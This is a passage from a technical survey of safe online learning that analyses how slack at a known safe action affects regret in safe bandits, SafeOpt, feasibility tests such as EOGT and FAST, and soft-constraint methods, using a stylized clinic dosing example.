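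The linear case starts from a ball of radius b around the origin in which every action is safe. The threshold is also b, so the origin has slack s = b. To bound κ*, suppose the mapping scales a proposal x̃ by the largest safe factor ρ < 1. Some constraint vector consistent with the data must give the scaled action a cost of exactly s, since otherwise the learner could have scaled it back less. But x̃ is in the optimistic set, so another consistent vector gives x̃ a cost of at most s and the scaled action a cost of at most ρs. The width of the scaled action is therefore at least (1 − ρ)s, while scaling adds at most (1 − ρ)LG to the loss. Dividing one by the other gives

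κ* ≤ LG/s.

The regret is then of order d√T/s, ignoring logarithms, which is the same order as OSOCO's. With m constraints, the bound in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* is m times as large, whereas OSOCO's depends on m only logarithmically.

For other constraint classes, κ* depends on more than slack. Suppose there are finitely many separate actions, and any two candidate constraint functions differ by at least u on some action already known to be safe. The learner can then identify the true function by playing known safe actions, and κ* is at most 1/u. Here, even with a large slack, the learner still needs safe actions that distinguish the candidates.

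### When no mapping works

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* also proves a lower bound. In each round, let V_κ be the extra loss from replacing the proposal with a safe action, minus κ times the width of that action, which measures the uncertainty it tests. If, for some κ > 0, the long-run average of V_κ stays above zero under every mapping from proposals to safe actions, then no algorithm that satisfies the constraint in every round can have regret that grows more slowly than T.

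The theorem assumes a fixed loss function, a finite eluder dimension, and unsafe actions that are exactly as good as the best safe one. Under its condition, the learner eventually reaches a set of safe actions whose costs it can estimate to any precision, but all of them are worse than the best safe action by at least a fixed amount. Even if the learner knew these costs exactly, it could not certify that any action outside the set is safe. The proof then gives the learner this whole set in advance, which can only help, and the learner still incurs at least that fixed amount of regret in every round.

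The theorem shows that learning requires some mapping with a good trade-off between loss and information, but not that regret must be proportional to κ*. For linear constraints, κ* is finite whenever the slack is positive, so the theorem gives the same conclusion for a slack of 0.2 as for one of 0.02. The case for an unavoidable factor of 1/s therefore depends on the two-action argument.

### A safety margin for a starting controller

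The same dependence appears in control problems, where each action also changes the state of a system. In *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026) study a system whose next state is an unknown linear function of its current state and the input, plus normally distributed noise. The cost is quadratic. At every step, the state and input must satisfy each linear limit with probability at least 1 − δ. Occasional breaches are allowed because no controller could rule them out when the noise is unbounded.

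The assumption here is that a safe controller is known, rather than a safe action. Applying no input must keep the system stable, and it must meet the probability requirement even with each limit lowered by a margin ε > 0. If applying no input does not satisfy these conditions, a known linear controller that does can run while the learner adds its inputs to the controller's.

The algorithm chooses an optimistic target for the covariance of the state and input, which describes how widely they fluctuate. It then mixes this target with the safe controller's covariance until the result is certain to meet the limits. The regret is of order √T, compared with T^(2/3) in earlier work on systems with more than one dimension. The regret's constant factor and the minimum run length are both polynomial in 1/ε.

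In the detailed proof, the initial exploration uses random inputs whose size is proportional to the margin ε, so the learner needs a number of rounds proportional to √T/ε² to estimate the system well enough. The later mixing step contributes another term of order √T/ε², because the proof converts the margin into a slack of order ε² in the variance. For a fixed limit β, however, tightening the constraint by ε reduces the permitted variance by an amount proportional to β² − (β − ε)², which is at least βε. A sharper calculation might therefore replace 1/ε² with 1/ε in the mixing term, but the exploration phase would still contribute 1/ε².

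## What breaks when the slack is zero

The regret bounds for safe bandits and safe online convex optimization have the slack s in a denominator, so they become infinite when the known safe action lies exactly on the constraint boundary. Pacchiano and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the known safe action has a constraint value strictly below the threshold. Such assumptions are necessary because, on some problems with zero slack, every learner that satisfies a hard constraint has regret proportional to T.

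### A learner that cannot take its first step

The following argument is this report's own. Suppose the learner may play any action of length at most 1, the known safe action is 0, and the threshold is also 0. The action 0 has cost 0, so its slack is zero. The cost vector φ has length 1 and is equally likely to point in any direction. To make the problem easier, let the learner know the reward vector θ, which also has length 1.

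While the learner plays 0, it observes φᵀ0 plus noise, which is only noise, so it learns nothing about φ, however long it continues. When it first plays another action x, φ is therefore still equally likely to point in any direction. This makes φ and −φ equally likely, and x violates the constraint under exactly one of them unless φᵀx = 0, which has probability zero. So the learner's first action other than 0 violates the constraint with probability 1/2.

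If the learner has probability p of ever playing an action other than 0, it violates the constraint with probability at least p/2. A hard constraint limits the probability of violation to δ, so p can be at most 2δ. With δ = 0.01, the learner plays 0 in every round of at least 98% of runs.

In those runs the learner loses the full reward gap Δ₀ every round. Half the time θ is a safe action and earns 1. Otherwise the best safe action lies on the boundary and earns √(1 − (φᵀθ)²), which averages about 0.64 in two dimensions. The average gap is about 0.82 in two dimensions and larger in higher dimensions. The decision to leave 0 cannot depend on φ, so if unsafe rounds cannot count as negative regret, the expected regret in two dimensions is at least 0.98 × 0.82 × T, or about 0.8T.

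Taking smaller steps does not make a violation less likely. A step of length 0.001 is just as likely to exceed the limit as a step of length 1, although it exceeds it by at most 0.001. The mixing rule allows no step of any size, because the largest safe weight s/(s + w) is zero when s = 0 and the possible overrun w is positive.

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* contains almost the same example, without the probabilities. The learner in it has a good method for minimizing losses and a good method for estimating linear constraints, but it can't use the second because it never gets informative data. The paper also shows that the two methods are enough if the learner only has to keep the sum of the constraint values small, so the difficulty comes from having to satisfy the constraint in every round.

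### Almost no slack

With a small positive slack s, the learner can eventually leave the known safe action, but a finite run may be too short for this to matter. Always playing the known safe action loses Δ₀T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the linear-bandit guarantee of (Δ₀/s)·d√T is lower than this only once T exceeds d²/s², and reducing it to a tenth of Δ₀T takes 100 times as many rounds. The next table gives both numbers of rounds for d = 10.

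| Slack s | Rounds until the guarantee equals Δ₀T | Rounds until it is a tenth of Δ₀T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 0.001 | 100 million | 10 billion |

For a run of T rounds in d dimensions, any slack below d/√T is too small to be useful by this measure. With ten dimensions and 10,000 rounds, that threshold is 0.1.

Raising the threshold in the impossibility example from 0 to s gives a rough explanation for d²/s². Every action of length at most s is then safe. Suppose the learner plays random actions of length s, and the noise has variance 1. The squared length of each action averages s²/d in each of the d directions, so after T rounds the error variance in each direction is about d/(Ts²). The squared error of the whole estimate is d times as large, or d²/(Ts²). Since φ has length 1, an estimate with a squared error above 1 is worse than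 guessing zero. The learner therefore needs about d²/s² rounds to learn anything useful about φ as a whole.

A learner that needs to know only a few directions could succeed sooner. The earlier lower bound for positive slack forces regret proportional to T only up to about 1/s² rounds, which is 100 rounds for a slack of 0.1. In ten dimensions, the two bounds leave open how well the best learner could do between 100 and 10,000 rounds.

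### Smooth constraints and SafeOpt

The same problem arises when the constraint is smooth but not linear. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the SafeOpt algorithm for this setting. One application is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where physicians want to find effective patterns without causing pain. The learner must keep an unknown function f at or above a threshold h in every round, so the slack of a point x is f(x) − h.

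In the original algorithm, f is both the reward and the safety function. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) allows safety constraints separate from the reward and uses the method to tune a quadrotor's controller. Good performance does not guarantee safety, since a controller that follows its path closely may still overshoot or exceed its input limits.

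SafeOpt starts from one or more *seed points* that are known to be safe. It models f with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every point an estimate and an error bar based on its similarity to the points already measured. It also assumes a known Lipschitz constant L, which means that f changes by at most L per unit of distance. If a seed has slack s, the value at distance r from it is at least h + s − Lr. This is safe as long as

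r ≤ s/L.

With noisy measurements, the learner knows f at the seed only to within an error ε, and the radius shrinks to (s − ε)/L. A seed on the boundary has s = 0, so the learner cannot certify any other point.

If the radius is positive, the learner can measure the newly certified points and use their slack to certify more. In each round, SafeOpt picks the most uncertain point among those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set.

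Suppose the points lie on a line, L = 1, and the slack rises by 0.5 per unit of distance to the right of the seed. Without noise, the slack at the farthest certified point grows by half with each expansion. The learner covers a distance of 1 in 5 expansions if the starting slack is 0.1, 10 if it is 0.01, and 16 if it is 0.001. If the starting slack is zero, the learner never moves, even though every point to the right is safe.

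When measurements are noisy, a learner with a small slack needs many more of them, because it has to reduce ε below s before the first expansion. The number needed is proportional to 1/s². The spacing of the points also matters, because SafeOpt chooses from a finite set. If neighbouring points are 0.05 apart and L = 1, a seed with a slack of 0.04 is no more useful than one on the boundary.

This is consistent with SafeOpt's guarantee, which compares the learner only with the best point it could reach from the seeds by repeated expansion at accuracy ε. If the only seed is on the boundary, the best reachable point is that seed, and a learner that never leaves it satisfies the guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that learning a constraint only to accuracy ε is equivalent to requiring a minimum slack of ε.

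*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) compares its algorithm with SafeOpt, which can start from a seed set of any size but may never reach the best safe action. The paper's algorithm is guaranteed to reach that action, but only if the seed set meets extra conditions. For linear constraints, the number of seeds has to grow only in proportion to the dimension.

The Lipschitz constant does not cause the failure at zero slack. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants of SafeOpt do not use it to compute the safe set. The method in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also relies on the Gaussian process alone, and certifies a point as safe when the point's whole error bar is on the safe side of the threshold.

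A short calculation shows why a boundary seed is no help here either. Suppose that before any data, every point has an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is −q, and error bars extend β standard deviations in each direction. The learner measures the seed exactly and finds the value −q. For another point whose value has a correlation of k with the seed's, where k is between 0 and 1, the new estimate is −qk and the standard deviation is √(1 − k²). The learner can certify this point only if −qk − β√(1 − k²) is at least −q, which requires

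q ≥ β√((1 + k)/(1 − k)).

The right-hand side is always larger than β. But if q is larger than β, every error bar was above the threshold before the learner measured anything, and the learner did not need a seed.

### A direction known to be safe

Zero slack at the known safe action does less harm if the learner knows how to get below the limit. If the clinic's side-effect limit were 0.4, its standard regimen would have no slack, but the clinic knows that halving the dose of medicine A halves the side effects. Starting from half that dose, one unit of A, would give it a slack of 0.2 and a gap-to-slack ratio of about 1.8 instead of an infinite one.

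More generally, suppose the learner knows a direction v along which the cost falls by at least κ per unit. Moving a distance α in that direction creates a slack of at least ακ. If the learner knows only that the cost doesn't rise along v, it can still move that way safely and estimate how much the cost falls. Detecting a slack of ακ takes on the order of 1/(ακ)² rounds. If the cost is constant along v, the learner gains no slack.

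In the impossibility example, knowing one safe direction usually makes learning possible. Suppose φ is two-dimensional and the learner knows that the action v, which has length 1, is safe. This rules out half of the possible cost vectors. If the remaining ones are equally likely, v has about a 94% chance of having a slack of at least 0.1. The learner can then use v as its known safe action.

The learner can also make progress with zero slack if the known safe action has different safety scores under the constraints it considers possible. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* makes an assumption of this kind for finite sets of actions. Suppose the clinic knows that the side effects per unit are either 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, or 0.15 for A and 0.9 for B. If the limit is 0.4, two units of A are safe in both cases but have zero slack in the first. By repeating this regimen, the clinic can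 tell whether its average side-effect score is 0.4 or 0.3. If it is 0.4, one unit of B is safe, with a slack of 0.1.

### Noise-free observations

Exact observations do not help a learner with zero slack. In the impossibility example, playing 0 returns exactly 0 for every possible cost vector. SafeOpt's expansion rule also gives a radius of zero when ε = 0.

If the slack is positive and observations are exact, however, the size of the slack barely affects regret. In a linear problem, the learner can play d small, safe actions that point in different directions, observe their costs, and solve for φ. It can then certify the best safe action, even if that action lies on the boundary. If the learner also knows the rewards, its total regret is only about dΔ₀, whether the slack is 0.1 or 0.0001.

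The size of the slack therefore matters relative to the noise. If the noise has scale R instead of 1, the threshold of d²/s² rounds becomes about R²d²/s². Halving the noise shortens the required run as much as doubling the slack does. But when the slack is exactly zero, no reduction in noise is enough unless the learner has other information about the constraint.

### A prior over the actions

Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety*, study a problem in which the known safe action has zero slack but the learner has a *prior*, a probability distribution over the reward of each other action. The safe action always earns 0, and the learner's expected reward must be at least 0 in every round. Each of the K other actions has a fixed reward, which the learner discovers exactly by playing it once.

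In each round, the learner picks a probability distribution over the actions. The distribution's expected reward, given the prior and everything observed so far, must be at least 0. An action with a positive expected reward can therefore offset the risk of trying one with a negative expected reward.

In one example, four actions have expected rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The learner can play the first action with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 2/3, because the expected reward of this mix is exactly 0. It can also play the first two actions on their own. But if both turn out to have negative rewards, which happens in about 0.4% of cases, it loses the chance to try the other two and has to play the safe action forever.

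The best long-run strategy combines any unexplored action that has a positive expected reward with the most promising one that has a negative expected reward. Bahar and colleagues prove this for an unlimited number of rounds, assuming that the actions with negative expected rewards can be ranked so that a higher-ranked action is at least as likely as a lower-ranked one to exceed any given reward.

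Once the learner finds an action that earns x > 0, it can use that action to explore all the others. It can try an action with a negative expected reward μ with probability

x/(x + |μ|).

This is the mixing weight s/(s + w) from linear bandits, with the discovered reward as the slack s and the expected shortfall as the overrun w. The convergence rate also depends on the slack. In long enough runs, the learner earns at least a fraction 1 − K(1 + γ/u)/T of the best possible total, where γ is the largest expected shortfall and u is a lower bound on the reward of the action used for mixing. With K = 4 and γ = 2, the loss is at most 12 rounds' worth of the best total if u = 1, and 84 rounds' worth if u = 0.1.

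The prior replaces the initial slack, but this works partly because the safety requirement is weaker. In the example with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, two patients in three would receive a treatment that the clinic expects to be worse than the safe one. This weaker requirement would even allow the learner to leave 0 in the impossibility example. Since φ is equally likely to point in any direction, every action has an expected cost of 0, although any step breaks the constraint with probability 1/2. For a hard constraint, a prior is enough only if, under that prior, some informative action is safe with probability close to 1, and even then the guarantee is only as reliable as the prior.

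### A fallback action and similar situations

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) replace slack with similarity between situations. In each round, the learner observes a situation described by n numbers and chooses whether to abstain or commit to an existing policy. Abstaining always earns 0 and reveals nothing about the policy. Committing earns at most 1 on average but can have an arbitrarily large expected loss.

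Liaw and Plaut assume that the policy's expected reward is positive in one familiar situation, placed at the origin, and changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. The situations come from a fixed probability distribution, so the learner can encounter new ones without changing its behaviour.

The algorithm abstains whenever a situation is farther than about ln T from the origin. It divides the region within that distance into small cubes and commits in each cube until it learns from the data that committing there is harmful. Because rewards change by at most L per unit of distance, the expected loss from one mistake is at most about L·ln T, which is about 14 when L = 1 and T is a million rounds.

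The regret bound is of order

(L + σ²)·T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·P,

where σ is the scale of the noise and P is the probability that a situation is farther than ln T from the origin. For any fixed distribution, P tends to zero as T grows, so the regret grows more slowly than T. Liaw and Plaut point out that earlier methods with a safe fallback usually have bounds that depend inversely on slack, whereas theirs depends on how often unfamiliar situations occur.

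The regret bound is useful only once it falls below T, because a learner that always abstains has regret of at most T over T rounds. Ignoring constants and the second term, this takes about 25 million rounds when each situation is described by one number, and about 10²⁰ when it is described by two. The algorithm may perform much better than the bound.

Similarity also does not help if every situation is unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut prove this using situations that all lie at distance T from the origin. Suppose T = 1,000 and L = 1. Committing might earn 1 in every situation, or it might earn 1 at the origin and lose 999 at distance 1,000. A learner that always abstains forgoes a total of 1,000 in the first case, and one that commits at least once loses at least 999 in the second. A learner cannot tell the two cases apart without committing, so its regret is proportional to T in at least one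 of them.

The algorithm does not satisfy a hard constraint that the expected reward stay at or above 0 in every round, because it commits in nearby situations before it knows whether doing so is beneficial. Under that constraint, its first commitment would have to be in a situation within r/L of the origin, where r is a known lower bound on the policy's expected reward at the origin. SafeOpt would use the same radius for a seed with slack r, so a hard constraint would make the learner depend on slack again.

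## Searching for a safe action when none is known

A new clinic may have no standard regimen, past records or trusted prior. It then has to try regimens without knowing whether they are safe, so it cannot satisfy a hard constraint. It can still try to keep the search short and the total violation small. It may also find that no regimen meets the limit.

Γ denotes the largest slack of any available action. If Γ is positive, it is the Slater constant. If Γ is negative, every action breaks the constraint, and the smallest violation is |Γ|. In the clinic example, the safest regimen is one unit of medicine A, with a side-effect score of 0.2. Γ is therefore 0.3 when the limit is 0.5, and −0.1 when the limit is 0.1. The clinic does not know this score or which regimen is safest.

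### Testing whether a safe action exists

Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback*, treat this as a hypothesis test of whether Γ is positive or negative. In each round of their method, EOGT (ellipsoidal optimistic-greedy test), the learner plays the action that would have the largest slack under the most favourable cost vectors in its confidence set. If there are several constraints, the learner also notes which one is tightest for that action under those cost vectors. It then adds the observed slack in that constraint to a running total Qₜ.

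The learner stops as soon as |Qₜ| exceeds

Bₜ = Σᵢ wᵢ + √(4t·log(22·log t/δ)),

where wᵢ is twice the confidence width of the action in round i, and t is at least 3. If Qₜ is positive at that point, the learner concludes that a safe action exists. If Qₜ is negative, it concludes that none does. The second term of Bₜ allows for noise in the observations. It comes from a version of the law of the iterated logarithm that covers all rounds at once, so the learner may check the total after every patient.

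To see why the sign is reliable, suppose first that a safe action exists. The favourable costs make the chosen action look at least as safe as the safest action really is, and they overstate its slack by at most wₜ. Its true slack in the noted constraint is therefore at least Γ − wₜ, and with high probability

Qₜ ≥ tΓ − Bₜ.

The total then never falls below −Bₜ, so the test cannot stop with the wrong answer. If no safe action exists, every action exceeds some limit by at least |Γ|. The noted constraint appears at least as tight as the one the action actually violates most, so Qₜ ≤ −t|Γ| + Bₜ. In both cases, the probability of a wrong answer is at most δ.

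The test has to stop once t|Γ| is larger than 2Bₜ. Since Bₜ grows like d√t, this takes about d²/Γ² rounds. The full bound on the average stopping time is of order

d²/Γ² + d·log(m/δ)/Γ²,

up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of constraints. Halving Γ makes the test about four times as long, while doubling m hardly matters.

If Γ is zero, the test may never stop. A clinic that has treated n patients without an answer can still conclude that |Γ| is at most about d/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms.

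The constants in the proof are very large. For d = 2, one constraint, Γ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the explicit bound is about 8.8 million rounds. Simulations suggest that the stopping rule runs longer than it needs to. Gangrade and colleagues tested two constraints on a unit ball, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and δ = 0.1. They varied the dimension from 2 to 10 and |Γ| from 0.2 to 1, with 50 runs per setting. The test gave the right answer in every run, although δ = 0.1 allows a 10% error rate.

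A few runs of EOGT may also last far longer than average, because the bound on the probability of a long test falls only polynomially with the test's length. A "tempered" version explores more in later rounds and makes very long tests exponentially unlikely, but the bound on its average length rises to d³/Γ².

### How many samples any test needs

For K separate arms and one constraint, Gangrade and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Any test with an error probability of at most δ ≤ 1/4 needs, on some problem where a safe arm exists, an average of at least

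(1 − 2δ)³K/(79Γ²)

samples. The noise in this result has variance 1/2. The proof uses a problem in which one arm has slack Γ and all the others are barely over the limit. The learner needs about 1/Γ² plays of the good arm to be confident in it. But it does not know which arm that is, so it has to spend a similar number of plays on many of the others.

For K = 10, Γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is

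0.9³ × 10/(79 × 0.01) ≈ 9.2 samples,

or less than one per arm. A standard calculation gives a much larger number. The data must distinguish this problem from one in which the good arm is also just over the limit. Each play of the good arm adds about Γ² = 0.01 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two cases, and an error rate of 5% requires a total of at least 0.9·ln 19 ≈ 2.65. The learner therefore has to play the good arm at least 265 times on average. The K-arm bound overtakes this figure only when there are 288 or more arms.

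For an upper bound, suppose the learner knows that Γ = 0.1 if a safe arm exists. It can play each of the ten arms about 2,120 times and conclude that a safe arm exists if any arm's average slack exceeds 0.05. This takes about 21,200 samples, so the best possible test needs between 265 and 21,200.

The lower bound matters mainly because it grows with K. Earlier results apply as δ tends to zero with K fixed, and in that limit the samples needed to find the one safe arm drop out of the leading term. For linear bandits, the lower bound is of order d/Γ², a factor of d below the upper bound for EOGT. Gaps of this size are common in linear bandit theory.

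Showing that no arm is safe can take longer than finding a safe one, because the learner must rule out every arm. If all ten arms are 0.1 over the limit, then by the same divergence calculation the learner must play each arm 265 times, or 2,650 plays in total.

### From a test to an action

A positive test result shows that a safe action exists but does not identify one. If the action set is convex, the average of the actions played so far is a natural candidate. Each of those actions has a slack of at least Γ − wₜ, and the slack of the average is at least the average of the slacks. The average of wₜ falls like d/√t, so after about d²/(ε²Γ²) rounds it is below εΓ and the average action has a slack of at least (1 − ε)Γ.

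Gangrade and colleagues tried a version of this in simulations, stopping as soon as the average action passed the pessimistic test. When a safe action existed, this typically took less than a tenth as many rounds as waiting for Qₜ to cross the boundary, but they have no proof of the speed-up.

The obstacle is computational, because choosing the action is NP-hard, as it is in DOSS. The usual simplification is to search over (2d)^m corner points, which is about ten trillion with ten dimensions and ten constraints. It also weakens the bound on the number of samples to d³/Γ².

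Gangrade, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) replace this step with random sampling in *Feasible Action Search for Bandit Linear Programs via Thompson Sampling*. Their algorithm, FAST, adds noise to the estimated constraint matrix and plays the action whose smallest slack under the noisy matrix is largest. The noise is coupled across the constraints, as in S-COLTS. If the action set is a polytope, finding this action requires solving one linear program. Gangrade and colleagues say that earlier methods could have needed days or years of computation to choose what to try, and that FAST reduces this to seconds.

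The user of FAST chooses an accuracy ε. Within about

d³/(ε²Γ²)

rounds, up to logarithmic factors, FAST either correctly reports that no safe action exists or returns an action with slack at least (1 − ε)Γ. For the clinic, where Γ = 0.3, an accuracy of ε = 0.5 guarantees a slack of 0.15. An accuracy of 0.1 guarantees 0.27 but takes up to 25 times as many rounds.

A learner can check such a claim without knowing Γ by comparing a lower bound on its candidate's slack with an upper bound on the slack of every action. If the lower bound is 0.27 and the upper bound is 0.30, the candidate has at least 90% of the largest possible slack.

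### Violations during the search

The search for a large slack soon stops choosing unsafe actions. In the optimistic version, the action in round t exceeds the limit by at most wₜ − Γ, so it can violate the limit only when the width wₜ is larger than Γ. In those rounds, wₜ is less than wₜ²/Γ. The squared widths sum to about d² over the whole search, ignoring logarithms, so the total violation is at most about d²/Γ.

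The published bound for FAST is d³/|Γ|. The random noise adds one factor of d, as it does to the number of rounds.

The bound on total violation does not contain ε because, once the widths are smaller than Γ, further rounds of the search improve the slack of actions that are already safe. A more accurate search therefore takes longer without increasing the bound.

If no safe action exists, every round adds at least |Γ| to the violation until the learner gives up. The learner gives up after about d³/Γ² rounds, so the total violation is also about d³/|Γ|. When Γ is negative but close to zero, the learner takes longest to recognize that no safe action exists, but each round can add less to the violation.

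### Search first, then learn under a hard constraint

Once the search has found a safe action, the learner can use it as the known safe action of a method such as S-COLTS. It then has a high-probability guarantee of no further violations. Gangrade and colleagues show that the combined plan has regret of order

d^(3/2)·√T/Γ,

up to logarithmic factors, and a total violation that does not grow with T. They describe it as the first method for safe linear bandits to achieve both without a known safe action. Methods that never certify an action have total violation that grows like √T.

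The next table shows how each part depends on Γ for d = 2, ε = 0.5, a reward gap of 1 and a million rounds of learning after the search. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the growth from row to row is meaningful.

| Largest slack Γ | Rounds of search | Violation during the search | Regret after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 360 | 27 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 3,200 | 80 | 59,000 |
| 0.02 | 80,000 | 400 | 286,000 |

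A learner could instead stop at the first action it can certify as safe, however little slack that action has. Four regimens, all safe at a limit of 0.5, illustrate what this might mean for the clinic.

| Starting regimen | Slack | Reward gap | Gap-to-slack ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 units of A | 0.02 | 0.34 | 17 |
| 0.2 units of A, 0.8 of B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 1.8 |
| 2 units of A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
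| 1 unit of A | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1.8 |

Starting from 2.4 units of A would multiply the later regret bound by 18, compared with 2.8 for one unit. The mixed regimen in the second row has a slack of only 0.06, but it is as good a start as one unit of A because it is already close to the best regimen. However, a search that measures only side effects cannot distinguish the first two rows. If the clinic knows nothing about relief except that the reward gap is at most 1, the ratio could be as high as 50 for a slack of 0.02 and 17 for a slack of 0.06, but no higher than 3.4 for a slack of 0.3.

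Actions with a large slack are also easier to certify as safe. An action with a slack of 0.02 takes about 225 times as many observations as one with a slack of 0.3.

How accurate the search should be depends on the length of the run. Let n = d³/Γ², and suppose that a round of the search loses about as much reward as a round spent on the action it finds, Δ₀. When Δ₀ is large compared with Γ, total regret is then roughly

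Δ₀·(n/ε² + √(nT)/(1 − ε)).

For T = 100n, an accuracy of ε = 0.5 gives 24nΔ₀. With ε = 0.1, the search alone could take all 100n rounds. For T = 1,000,000n, ε = 0.1 is better, giving about 1,200nΔ₀ compared with 2,000nΔ₀ for ε = 0.5. A search more accurate than ε = 0.5 can at most halve the leading term, so a rough search is enough unless the run is very long.

### Searching directly for the best safe policy

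The learner could also look for the best safe policy from the start, without first finding the safest action, but this usually takes much longer. Gangrade and colleagues estimated that the best method they knew of in 2024 needs about d²/η² samples to find a linear-bandit action within η of the best. With η = 0.01 and Γ = 0.3, this is 900 times the d²/Γ² samples needed to test for a safe action. The best action typically lies on the constraint boundary, where a small error in the estimated constraint value matters most.

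Researchers call this kind of problem *pure exploration* because only the final recommendation counts, not the reward earned along the way. *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Carlsson, Basu and colleagues, 2024) studies problems where the answer may be a mixture of arms instead of a single best arm. In *Learning to Explore With Lagrangians For Bandits Under Unknown Constraints* (Das and Basu, 2026), the learner must also estimate the constraints, and the goal is to find a feasible policy whose reward is within a chosen tolerance of the best.

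The tolerance is necessary. Das, Azize and Basu, in *Safely Optimal* (2026), show that identifying the exact safe optimum is statistically unstable. A version of the two-arm problem from the lower-bound section illustrates the difficulty. The safe arm has reward 0 and slack 0.1. The other arm has reward 1 and exceeds the limit by an unknown amount c. If the constraint applies to the average cost of the policy, the best policy plays the second arm with probability

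p* = 0.1/(0.1 + c).

For c = 0.1 this is 0.5, and for c = 0.101 it is about 0.4975. Any change in c, however small, changes the correct answer. A finite number of noisy observations leaves a range of possible values for c, so the learner can never be confident that any p is exactly right. In ordinary best-arm identification, by contrast, small changes in the rewards do not change the answer as long as one arm is strictly better than the others.

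A tiny change in an action's cost can also change which action is correct. Suppose a surgeon must choose a single operation, and the best one has an average cost exactly at the limit. If its cost were one part in a billion higher, it would be unsafe, and the correct choice would be a different operation, perhaps a much worse one. Telling the two cases apart would take on the order of 10¹⁸ observations. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* shows that the same uncertainty about the boundary forces regret or violations of order √T on some otherwise easy problems.

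If the learner may return a safe policy that is slightly worse than the best, the two-arm problem has a stable solution. Suppose c = 0.1 and the learner knows it to within 0.002. It can assume the highest value in its range, which is at most 0.104, and play the second arm with probability 0.1/0.204 ≈ 0.490. This policy is safe and loses at most 0.01 of reward. With noise of variance 1 and 95% confidence, it takes about 960,000 observations of the second arm to estimate c this precisely.

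Das and colleagues prove two lower bounds on the number of samples needed for this relaxed goal, one for unrelated arms and one for linear bandits. Both allow several unknown constraints. Their algorithm, PRUNE, puts its current estimates of the rewards and costs into the lower bound and solves for the best sampling proportions. Two new stopping rules determine when it can make a recommendation. PRUNE is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its number of samples matches the lower bound as the permitted error probability tends to zero. The results on feasibility testing are a reason for caution, because a bound of this kind can leave out the samples needed to search among many arms at an ordinary error rate such as 5%.

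In another version of the problem, the number of samples is fixed in advance and the goal is to minimize the probability of a wrong answer. Bian and Tan (2025) use posterior sampling for this version in *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* and report better accuracy than several benchmark algorithms in their experiments.

A bound on the number of samples does not limit the harm done while collecting them. In the two-arm example, each observation of the second arm exceeds the limit by 0.1, so 960,000 observations produce a total violation of 96,000. That may be acceptable in a simulator or a laboratory. When treating patients, the clinic would do better to find a regimen with a large slack first and approach the limit from there.

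## Accepting some violations instead of a certificate

A learner without a certificate can start earning reward at once, without first searching for a safe action, if it accepts some unsafe rounds. Under this soft constraint, regret and total violation can both stay near √T, with bounds that don't depend on the slack. The bounds depend on the slack again once the violations have to stop.

### Optimism about reward and safety

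The learner can play the actions DOSS proposes without scaling them back. DOSS is the algorithm that picks the action with the highest optimistic reward among those that might still be safe.

Let w be the confidence width of the action the algorithm plays. The action might be safe, so its estimated cost minus w is at most the limit τ. Its true cost is at most the estimate plus w, so it exceeds τ by at most 2w.

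The same reasoning works for reward. With high probability, the best safe action x* is among the candidates, so the chosen action's optimistic reward is at least the true reward of x*. The optimistic reward exceeds the chosen action's true reward by at most 2w, so the learner loses at most 2w in the round relative to x*.

By the elliptical potential lemma, the confidence widths of the played actions add up to about d√T, ignoring logarithms. Regret and violation are therefore both of order d√T. Neither rate depends on the slack, because the learner never mixes its chosen action with the known safe one, and each unsafe round gives it an undiluted measurement in the direction where its estimate was wrong.

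For example, suppose the limit is 0.5 and the clinic estimates a regimen's side effects at 0.55 with a width of 0.10. The regimen is a candidate because its true score could be as low as 0.45. The true score is at most 0.65.

The first few patients may fare much worse. A clinic with no data cannot rule out any regimen, so it picks the one with the most potential relief, which is the largest dose available. If that dose is three units of a single medicine, the first patient's side-effect score is 0.6 with medicine A or 1.5 with medicine B.

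Large violations become rare. The squared widths add up to about d², so the learner exceeds the limit by more than ε in at most about d²/ε² rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. With two medicines, this bound is about 400 patients for an excess of 0.1 and 40,000 for an excess of 0.01.

*Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) argues that small violations are often acceptable in practice. A side-effect score slightly above the limit has almost the same effect on a patient's health as one at the limit, and engineers usually build in a safety factor. The constraint also applies only to an average, so some patients on a safe regimen have bad reactions anyway. These arguments apply to the long run of small violations, but not to a threefold overdose at the start. A clinic would need to limit the available doses before using this method.

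### Regret and violation cannot both be small

Chen and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has expected regret or expected violation of order √T on some problem. Their proof uses a single dose x between 0 and 1, with reward x and cost ax. The cost must not exceed 1/4, and the unknown a is either (1 − κ)/2 or (1 + κ)/2, where κ = 1/√T.

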